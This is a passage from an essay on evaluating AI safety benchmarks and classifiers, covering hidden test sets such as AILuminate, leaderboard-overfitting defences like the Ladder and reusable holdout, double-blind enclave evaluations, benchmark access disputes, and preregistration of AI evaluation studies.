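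They argue that the grades are largely protected because the same bias affects the reference system, but this is only partly true. Suppose the reference breaks the rules in 2% of replies and another system does so in 0.5%. If the judges catch every violation but also flag 2% of acceptable replies, the measured rates are 4.0% and 2.5%. The ratio of the system's rate to the reference's rises from 0.25 to 0.63, and the system's grade drops from Very Good to Good.

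#### AILuminate in 2026

The benchmark has grown since version 1.0. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists 59,624 prompts, 109 tested models, and safety tests in English, French and Chinese. A draft version adds jailbreaks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models earned ratings of Good or Very Good under normal use, and every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts.

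MLCommons also expects its hidden prompts to become less useful over time, even if nobody leaks them, because prompts that challenged last year's models may no longer distinguish between this year's. In April, MLCommons (2026) announced a system that will retire prompts when their measured usefulness falls. It will draw on item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Qualified people will review replies that the judges are unsure about. MLCommons planned to build the first working parts during 2026.

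### What a hidden test of classifiers would need

Hidden tests of safety classifiers seem rare. The reports on WildGuard, Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and YuFeng-XGuard list none run by an outside body. Only OpenAI can see its internal test set, which it used to test its own models. Older hidden tests include the Kaggle contests that Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, ran for classifiers of toxic comments. In a neighbouring field, *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a similar programme for detectors of AI-written text.

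AILuminate has much of the necessary organisation, but MLCommons would have to change the test in several ways.

- **Harmless examples.** All the prompts are meant to elicit harm, so they can't reveal a prompt classifier's false alarms. The set would need ordinary prompts and harmless ones that look dangerous.
- **Human gold labels.** The present judges include safety classifiers, so a classifier related to one of them would get credit for sharing its mistakes. Three human labels for each of 12,000 replies would mean 36,000 judgments.
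- **More violating replies.** If 5% of 12,000 replies broke the rules, a recall near 80% would still be uncertain by about three points either way. MLCommons could collect more violations from weaker or jailbroken models.
- **A stated policy and fixed thresholds.** Developers would need to know the definition of harm, and to choose a threshold before seeing any hidden scores.
- **Different scores.** Operators would need recall and the false positive rate for each classifier, not a grade based on the share of violating replies.

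Test prompts would be easier to keep secret for safety classifiers than for chat systems, because many classifiers are open models that the holder of the prompts can download and test on its own computers.

### Limiting what scores reveal

A hidden set still leaks information if developers can submit many versions and see an exact score each time. Two mechanisms reduce this leakage.

#### The Ladder

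Blum and Hardt, who showed how random guesses can climb a leaderboard, also proposed a defence. Their Ladder mechanism publishes a new score only if it beats the best published one by a set margin:

1. Score the new classifier on the hidden set.
2. If its accuracy exceeds the best published score by more than the margin, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

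With a margin of one point, six submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Hidden accuracy | Best published score before | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.3% | None | 84% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 84% | 84% |
| 4 | 85.6% | 84% | 86% |
| 5 | 86.4% | 86% | 86% |
| 6 | 87.2% | 86% | 87% |

The developer can't tell that submission 2 was better than submission 3, so it can't keep small changes that happen to suit the hidden examples. After the first submission, the published score can rise at most 15 times, however many versions the developer tries. The random-guess attack also fails because the attacker no longer learns which lists scored slightly above 50%.

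For the Ladder's best published score, the possible error after k submissions on n examples is of order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), which grows far more slowly with k than the √(k / n) for exact scores. On 1,725 examples, the Ladder's possible error is about 19 points after 100 submissions and 21 after 10,000, while that for exact scores rises from 24 points to more than 100. These are rough worst cases that ignore constant factors, not typical errors, but they show that the Ladder can't make a small test set precise. A developer using the Ladder also won't find out if their classifier really improved by half a point.

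The organiser has to choose the margin, but Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically, by requiring an improvement of more than one standard error in a paired comparison with the previous best.

#### The reusable holdout

The reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed in 2015, can be used to evaluate any classifier, not just the best one. It requires two datasets from the same source, one visible to the developer and one hidden.

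1. The developer asks for a classifier's accuracy.
2. The mechanism calculates the accuracy on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, to which it has added random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the accuracy on the visible set.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the accuracy on the hidden set, again with noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
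5. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is four points. If a classifier scores 90% on the visible set and 89% on the hidden set, the developer would usually get the answer "90%" and learn only that the two scores are close. If it scores 95% and 86%, the developer would get an answer near 86% and learn that the classifier has overfitted. The noise prevents the developer from working out the labels of individual examples.

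Dwork and colleagues tested this on data with random labels, where no classifier's true accuracy can exceed 50%. When they repeatedly used an ordinary holdout to choose features, accuracy on that holdout rose to about 63%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

This mechanism would suit AILuminate, which has matching practice and official sets. AILuminate's five grades already reveal less than exact percentages would, but it has no budget and adds no noise.

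### When the developer runs the model

An evaluator testing a model that only its developer can run normally sends the prompts to the developer's server, where the developer could record them. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside prompts confidential at Google. An evaluator can't check that such promises are kept, though they may well be.

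MLCommons also has to arrange its tests with providers in advance, because thousands of harmful prompts would otherwise set off their abuse detection. Providers therefore know which traffic comes from the test and could in principle treat it differently. MLCommons forbids companies from advertising a result for a system whose weights, instructions or safety features differ from those it tested, and can ban offenders.

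In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried a technical solution with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Google and the evaluator each checked a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software, then Google sent in the weights and the evaluator sent in the prompts. AVERI, an evaluation institute, used AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had processed before, and scored the replies itself. Singapore's institute ran a similar test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the replies, and the evaluators never saw the weights. A 2024 trial had used only public data and the old model GPT-2.

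The guarantee still has gaps. The method assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't work together against a user, but in this pilot the cloud provider was Google, whose model was being tested. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint, and AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code. Trask and colleagues disclose these limits. They report no score for the model, so the pilot shows that such a test can run but not whether secrecy changes the result.

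### Who checks the holder?

Researchers found wrong labels and inconsistent counts in public test sets because they could read the data. With a hidden set, outsiders have to trust the holder's labels. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose using enclaves so that users can verify that a benchmark result is genuine. This could prove that a particular test produced a particular score, but not that the labels were right.

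Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, complain that the wider community can't corroborate outside evaluators' private tests, and that the UK institute published results without naming the models. Public benchmarks don't guarantee independent checks either. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. But anyone can rerun a public test when a score looks suspicious, which isn't possible with a hidden test.

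The holder of the test data may also have interests of its own. The working group behind AILuminate includes people from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose systems the benchmark grades, and sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the first results. MLCommons answers that its board balances companies and academia, and that it can publish its methods and keep auditable records while keeping the prompts private. It also cites BenchRisk, which it calls an independent framework. AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, where the median for 26 benchmarks was 5. However, the AILuminate paper includes an early version of BenchRisk's questionnaire as an appendix, with answers from two members of the AILuminate team.

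### Disputes over access

A test hidden from the public can still favour some of the companies it ranks. Singh and colleagues criticised both the private testing of variants on Chatbot Arena and the unequal access to its data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about 20% of all the data from the site's contests, while 83 open models together received about 30%.

LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that the study contained errors and that every developer may submit models for private testing. It also said it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, which prevents the developer from reporting its best test result. This rule has limited effect because a developer can release whichever variant scored highest. New votes collected after the release would remove the resulting bias.

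Meta faced a separate complaint in April 2025, when it advertised a high Chatbot Arena rank for a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it had released. Meta said it had described that version as experimental and optimised for chat. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also tested the public version, which ranked far lower, and changed its own rules.

The research group Epoch AI kept the difficult mathematics problems in its FrontierMath benchmark hidden from the public. In December 2024 it emerged that OpenAI, whose models were tested on the benchmark, had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for transparency. He also said that OpenAI had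 agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was preparing a separate holdout set to check OpenAI's results independently.

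## Would registering the analysis in advance help?

Even with a hidden test set, a team can choose what to report after seeing the scores. Preregistration is meant to expose that choice. The team writes down its hypotheses, data, exclusion rules and analysis before it sees any results, and deposits the document in an archive that records the date. The team may still change the analysis or explore the data further, but readers can compare the paper with the plan to see which analyses it planned.

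In a registered report, a journal's referees also judge the plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal promises to publish the results however they turn out. Without that promise, a team can preregister a study and still leave a disappointing result unpublished.

### The record in medicine and psychology

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large US trials on cardiovascular disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 (8%) found one. Trials changed in other ways over the same years, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

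In psychology, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers in *An Excess of Positive Results*. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of this gap could arise because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt.

Preregistration without review has a weaker record. *Preregistration in Practice* (Olmo van den Akker and colleagues, 2024) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they reported positive results just as often.

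One reason may be that researchers depart from their plans without saying so. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered outcomes. Fifty-eight had discrepancies that called for a correction letter, and the trials averaged 5.4 undeclared extra outcomes each. Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, compared early preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* with their plans. Every study departed from its plan, and all but one had at least one departure that was not fully disclosed. Registering a plan therefore does little for readers unless someone compares it with the paper.

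### Early attempts in machine learning

In 2020, a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS tried something close to registered reports. Reviewers judged proposals without results, and the accepted teams then ran their experiments.

Later work adapted preregistration to predictive models, whose developers often can't say in advance which type of model they will use. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman describes a two-part form. Before training, researchers state the prediction problem, data, metrics and baselines. After training, but before they open the test data, they add the final method.

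Hullman and her co-authors watched six doctoral students use the form for an assigned task, predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students had to be reminded to be specific about metrics and data transformations. The researchers also asked what the students would have done after a disappointing test score, and half described steps such as retuning the model and trying the test data again. The students had just heard why preregistration matters, so filling in a form may not change habits by itself. Hullman calls preregistration an honour system and warns against treating it as a mark of good science.

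### PREP-Eval

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a full protocol for AI evaluations, adapted largely from a standard procedure for data-mining projects. The protocol has six phases and two deposits.

| Phase | What the team does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals | States the purpose, the system under test and how precise the result must be | Part of the registration |
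| 2. Design | Chooses and justifies the test methods and the analysis | Part of the registration |
| 3. Plan | Sets out stages, resources and outputs, and asks for comments | Step 3.2: deposits phases 1 to 3 in a time-stamped archive |
| 4. Data collection | Runs pilots, then the full test | Changes to the plan |
| 5. Analysis | Explores the data, then runs the planned analysis | Changes to the plan |
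| 6. Review | Draws conclusions and decides what to do next | Step 6.4: deposits the final report and explains every departure |

Carro and colleagues regard departures from the plan as completely acceptable if the team explains them. This makes the protocol easier to adopt, but it also lets a team revise its analysis in phase 5 after looking at the data. Suppose a team sees that its classifier loses when unreadable outputs count as errors, and then excludes them. If it documents the change, it has followed the protocol, but readers should treat the new result as exploratory.

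The registration may also be private. A regulator or review board can still check a private plan, but readers of the paper can't unless the team releases it.

In the appendices, Carro and colleagues apply their protocol to five already published studies and one hypothetical case. They do not test whether teams that use the protocol report less selectively.

### A registered study with 18 analyses, then 384

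In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked whether language models give safe answers as often when they run inside a scaffold, which is software that adds extra steps around the model. He registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before testing six models on four benchmarks, with no scaffold and with three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold lets the model call simple tools while it reasons. The multi-agent scaffold uses a second copy of the model to criticise the draft answer. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

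Across 60,112 scored answers, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers from 75.9% to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). The other two scaffolds each lowered it by 0.8 points. Those smaller drops are statistically significant, but they fall within the two-point margin that Gringras had registered in advance for differences too small to matter. If he hadn't registered the margin, a reader might suspect him of choosing it to fit the result.

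He also registered four predictions about particular benchmarks and reports that only one held up. Papers in this field rarely discuss failed predictions in much detail.

#### How a specification curve works

A specification is one complete set of analysis choices. To draw a specification curve, a researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, runs the analysis with every combination, and plots the estimates in order of size. Readers can then see how much the finding depends on particular choices.

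Gringras's main curve varies three choices:

- **Benchmarks:** all four, all but the sycophancy set (which tests whether a model tells users what they want to hear), or all but the refusal set.
- **Models:** all six, all but DeepSeek, or all but Claude Opus.
- **Unreadable answers:** count them as unsafe, or leave them out.

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications. For each, Gringras calculated an odds ratio, the odds of a safe answer with the scaffold divided by the odds without it. For map-reduce, the ratio ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 and was significantly below 1 in all 18. The multi-agent effect was significant in 15 and the ReAct effect in 12, so those two effects are much less certain.

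A larger, exploratory specification curve varies nine choices, giving 384 specifications. Map-reduce appears in 256 of them and significantly lowered safety in 233 of those. The multi-agent scaffold lowered safety slightly in the main analysis, but 74.2% of specifications in the larger curve show a significant improvement.

The 18 results reuse the same answers, so they are not independent confirmations. A specification curve also covers only the choices the researcher includes, and none of these 18 specifications varies the test format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually drops the answer options when it splits a question. In a follow-up experiment, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on four of five benchmarks. The 7.3-point drop may therefore reflect the test format more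 than the models' safety.

A team testing a safety classifier could combine two threshold rules, four ways of handling unreadable outputs and three selections of test sets, and publish the classifier's lead over a rival under all 24 combinations. It could do this using predictions it already has.

#### The log of departures

Gringras lists nine departures from the plan, four marked as resolved. The others include a different statistical model, a sixth language model, and an output limit of 1,024 tokens instead of the 2,048 planned for scaffolds, which he attributes to a configuration error. He had also planned 1,000 to 2,000 specifications. Readers can judge each listed change, but they have to trust that the list is complete.

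Some events were impossible to plan for. Gringras discarded 2,000 answers because the provider had served a different version of Gemini from the one he was testing.

### Forecasts that changed after release

OpenAI preregistered its forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave in actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the team based its forecasts on the rates.

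They registered the hypotheses that the forecasts would beat a simple guess that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and would also beat predictions based on OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. A third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit found none.

The team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. By that date the period under study was over, but according to the paper nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. After looking, the team found a programming error in the predictions from difficult prompts. It also found that someone had copied one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 replies when the true figure was 267.7. Both errors had favoured the new method.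 The paper gives p-values for every stage:

| Stage | Against the previous model's rates | Against the difficult-prompt test |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, outcomes not yet seen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Errors corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts never significantly beat the simple guess. They beat the difficult-prompt test only after the April change, and the corrections weakened that result. The significance test for that comparison takes the differences in nine categories and tries all 2⁹ = 512 combinations of plus and minus signs. In April, 3 combinations favoured the forecasts at least as much as the real result did. After the corrections, 24 did, which gives p = 24/512 ≈ 0.047. Williams and colleagues say that the final result should not count as confirmatory, even though p is below 0.05.

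Correcting the errors was right, because a rule against changing anything after the outcomes were known would have left a false number in the paper. The team dated every version, so readers can separate what it predicted before release from what it calculated later.

The plan also helps readers interpret the paper's opening figure, which highlights the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of these, the forecasts beat the simple guess that rates would not change, compared with 3 of the other 9. None of the registered hypotheses concerns the highlighted subset, and a guess of no change is bound to do badly where rates changed.

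### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. If a language model is already public, a researcher can try dozens of prompts in an afternoon, keep the one that gives the desired result, and then register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers settle the procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the final analysis on the first qualifying model released after registration.

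They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. Models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. They prepared 11 combinations of prompts and settings, some deliberately leading. They counted a combination as a successful "hack" if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

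After trying 14 models, the team registered its own experiment on 25 March 2026 and then tested six newer ones. Seven hacks had worked on the last model before registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible release. With only seven cases, the interval for that failure rate runs from 49% to 97%. The tests on the other five models were exploratory follow-ups. Across all 20 models, about 73% of hacks failed on the next model in each task.

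The diary result is weaker than it looks. By a count of the published table, 24% of all readable combinations of model and settings crossed the 53% line, and 27% of the hacks crossed it again on the next model. The hacks carried over about as often as combinations in general crossed the line, which suggests that most were chance results on 100 diary pairs. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. On the peer reviews, 26% of hacks carried over, while 12% of all combinations crossed the line, so some of those prompts probably had a lasting effect.

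Stopping chance results is still worthwhile, since selective reporting often exploits them. A classifier team could apply the same idea to its test data by fixing its classifier, registering a list of prompts, and then testing on replies from the next chat model to be released. Nobody could have tuned a response classifier to those replies, although people would have to label them.

### An example registration

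The following plan is for an invented classifier that labels prompts. Several of its items, including the rules for unreadable outputs, come from Thomas and colleagues' template.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Classifier | The version whose file fingerprint appears in the registration. No further training. |
| Main test set | 3,000 user prompts collected after the registration date, about half of them harmful. A random 1,000 serve for validation and 2,000 for the test. Three annotators label each prompt under an attached policy, without seeing any classifier's verdict. |
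| Other test sets | WildGuardTest (1,725 prompts), the full ToxicChat test set (5,083) and XSTest (450), with their published labels. |
| Baselines | Qwen3Guard-8B, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 8B, each with its developer's published prompt and recommended settings, copied into the registration. |
| Threshold rule | For every tool, the threshold with the highest accuracy on the 1,000 validation prompts, used unchanged on all four test sets. Qwen3Guard's score is the combined probability of "unsafe" and "controversial". |
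| Primary comparison | Accuracy of the new classifier minus that of Qwen3Guard-8B on the 2,000 new prompts, with a paired 95% interval. |
| Smallest difference that matters | Two points. The team claims a useful lead only if the whole interval is above two. If the interval is above zero but includes two, the team reports a lead of uncertain value. |
| Multiplicity | Three rivals on four sets make 12 comparisons. Holm's correction applies to the 11 secondary ones. |
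| Unreadable outputs | One rerun with the same settings, then count as "harmful" for every tool. An appendix gives the results under the other treatments. |
| Reporting | All 12 comparisons, recall and false positive rate for every tool, and a dated list of changes that says who had seen which scores. |

If two classifiers disagree on 10% of prompts, 2,000 prompts give an interval of about ±1.4 points around the measured lead. If the true lead is four points, the test would have about an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds two. A team that expects a smaller lead needs more prompts, and is better off learning this before it pays the annotators.

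The threshold rule treats Qwen3Guard's third label the same way on every test set, so neither side can switch modes between sets. The rule could still produce a bad threshold, as when Ding and colleagues' tuned threshold apparently made WildGuard flag everything. To catch this, the team could check that no tool flags more than 90% of the validation prompts, and look for faults in the set-up, before opening the test data.

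The example counts an output as harmful if it is still unreadable after a rerun, whereas Thomas and colleagues dropped such outputs. Either rule is defensible if the team chooses it before seeing which one favours its classifier.

### Objections

#### Public test data

A team can download ToxicChat, run every analysis, and register the one with the most favorable result the next day. The registration would be genuine but nearly worthless, because the team would have chosen the analysis after seeing the results. In the example, the primary comparison therefore uses new prompts, and the public sets are secondary. A hidden test set would serve the same purpose.

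A determined team could also register many plans privately and reveal only the successful one. Thomas and colleagues note that one registry, AsPredicted, blocks near-duplicate plans, and that another, the Open Science Framework, makes plans public after an embargo. These measures make selective disclosure harder but can't rule it out.

#### Exploration

Some of the most useful findings are unplanned. Gringras designed his experiment on question formats only after the main results made him suspect the map-reduce scaffold. He fixed the design before collecting the new data and labelled the experiment exploratory. His original registration did not prevent this experiment, which may matter more to other testers than his registered hypotheses.

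Purely exploratory work can be hard to register in advance, as one of the students in Hullman's trial realised about his earlier research on how language models behave. This difficulty rarely applies to papers that introduce a classifier, because their main claim is a comparison that the team could have specified beforehand.

#### Vague plans

A promise to "compare F1 on five standard benchmarks" rules out very little. With 11 test sets available, there are 462 ways to pick five, and the team can still choose the thresholds and the rival classifiers. Thomas and colleagues suggest that an outsider must be able to tell from the plan whether a newly released model is eligible under their rule. This is a good standard for classifier tests too, where two strangers with the same plan and the same predictions should produce the same table.

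#### Speed

Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol poorly suits evaluations with very short deadlines. They also report that the UK's AI Security Institute uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality. A plan like the example is about a page long, and evaluators have to make most of its decisions anyway. Waiting for the next model takes longer, but the median wait in Thomas and colleagues' study was only about ten days. Collecting and labelling 3,000 new prompts would probably take longer than writing the plan or waiting for a model.

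#### Sensitive work

A short forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, raises the risk that a public registry could draw attention to dangerous research. Leaving such projects out might not help, because a newcomer could spot the gaps. Registering a study and then withholding its results may also reveal something. The post adds that private work would stay outside the registry and that writing up negative results takes effort. It concludes that the idea doesn't look very good overall. Small grants for writing up negative results might achieve some of the benefit at lower cost.

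The problem is milder for safety classifiers, because a plan can name the test sets, competing classifiers and threshold rule without including any working attacks. Carro and colleagues let teams remove sensitive details before they deposit a plan. A team could also publish only a digital fingerprint of the full plan at first, then release the plan with the paper so that readers can check that it hasn't changed.

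### Problems that a plan leaves in place

Gringras registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, but they were factual questions about the models themselves, such as whether a model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. He noticed the mistake, replaced the questions through an addendum, and kept the old ones as a control. A team that missed the mistake could have followed its registered plan exactly and published a sycophancy score that didn't measure sycophancy.

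A registered plan doesn't correct wrong labels either, so a classifier can still score higher by making the same mistakes as the annotators. If the 3,000 prompts in the example come from one small website, the result may not apply to users elsewhere. A team can also register a comparison with a weak rival, or a test too small to detect the difference the team cares about.

Referees of a registered report could catch some of these problems, because they would see the questions, the labelling policy and the choice of competing classifiers while the team could still change them. An ordinary registry only stores the plan, so perhaps nobody will read it critically until the paper appears.
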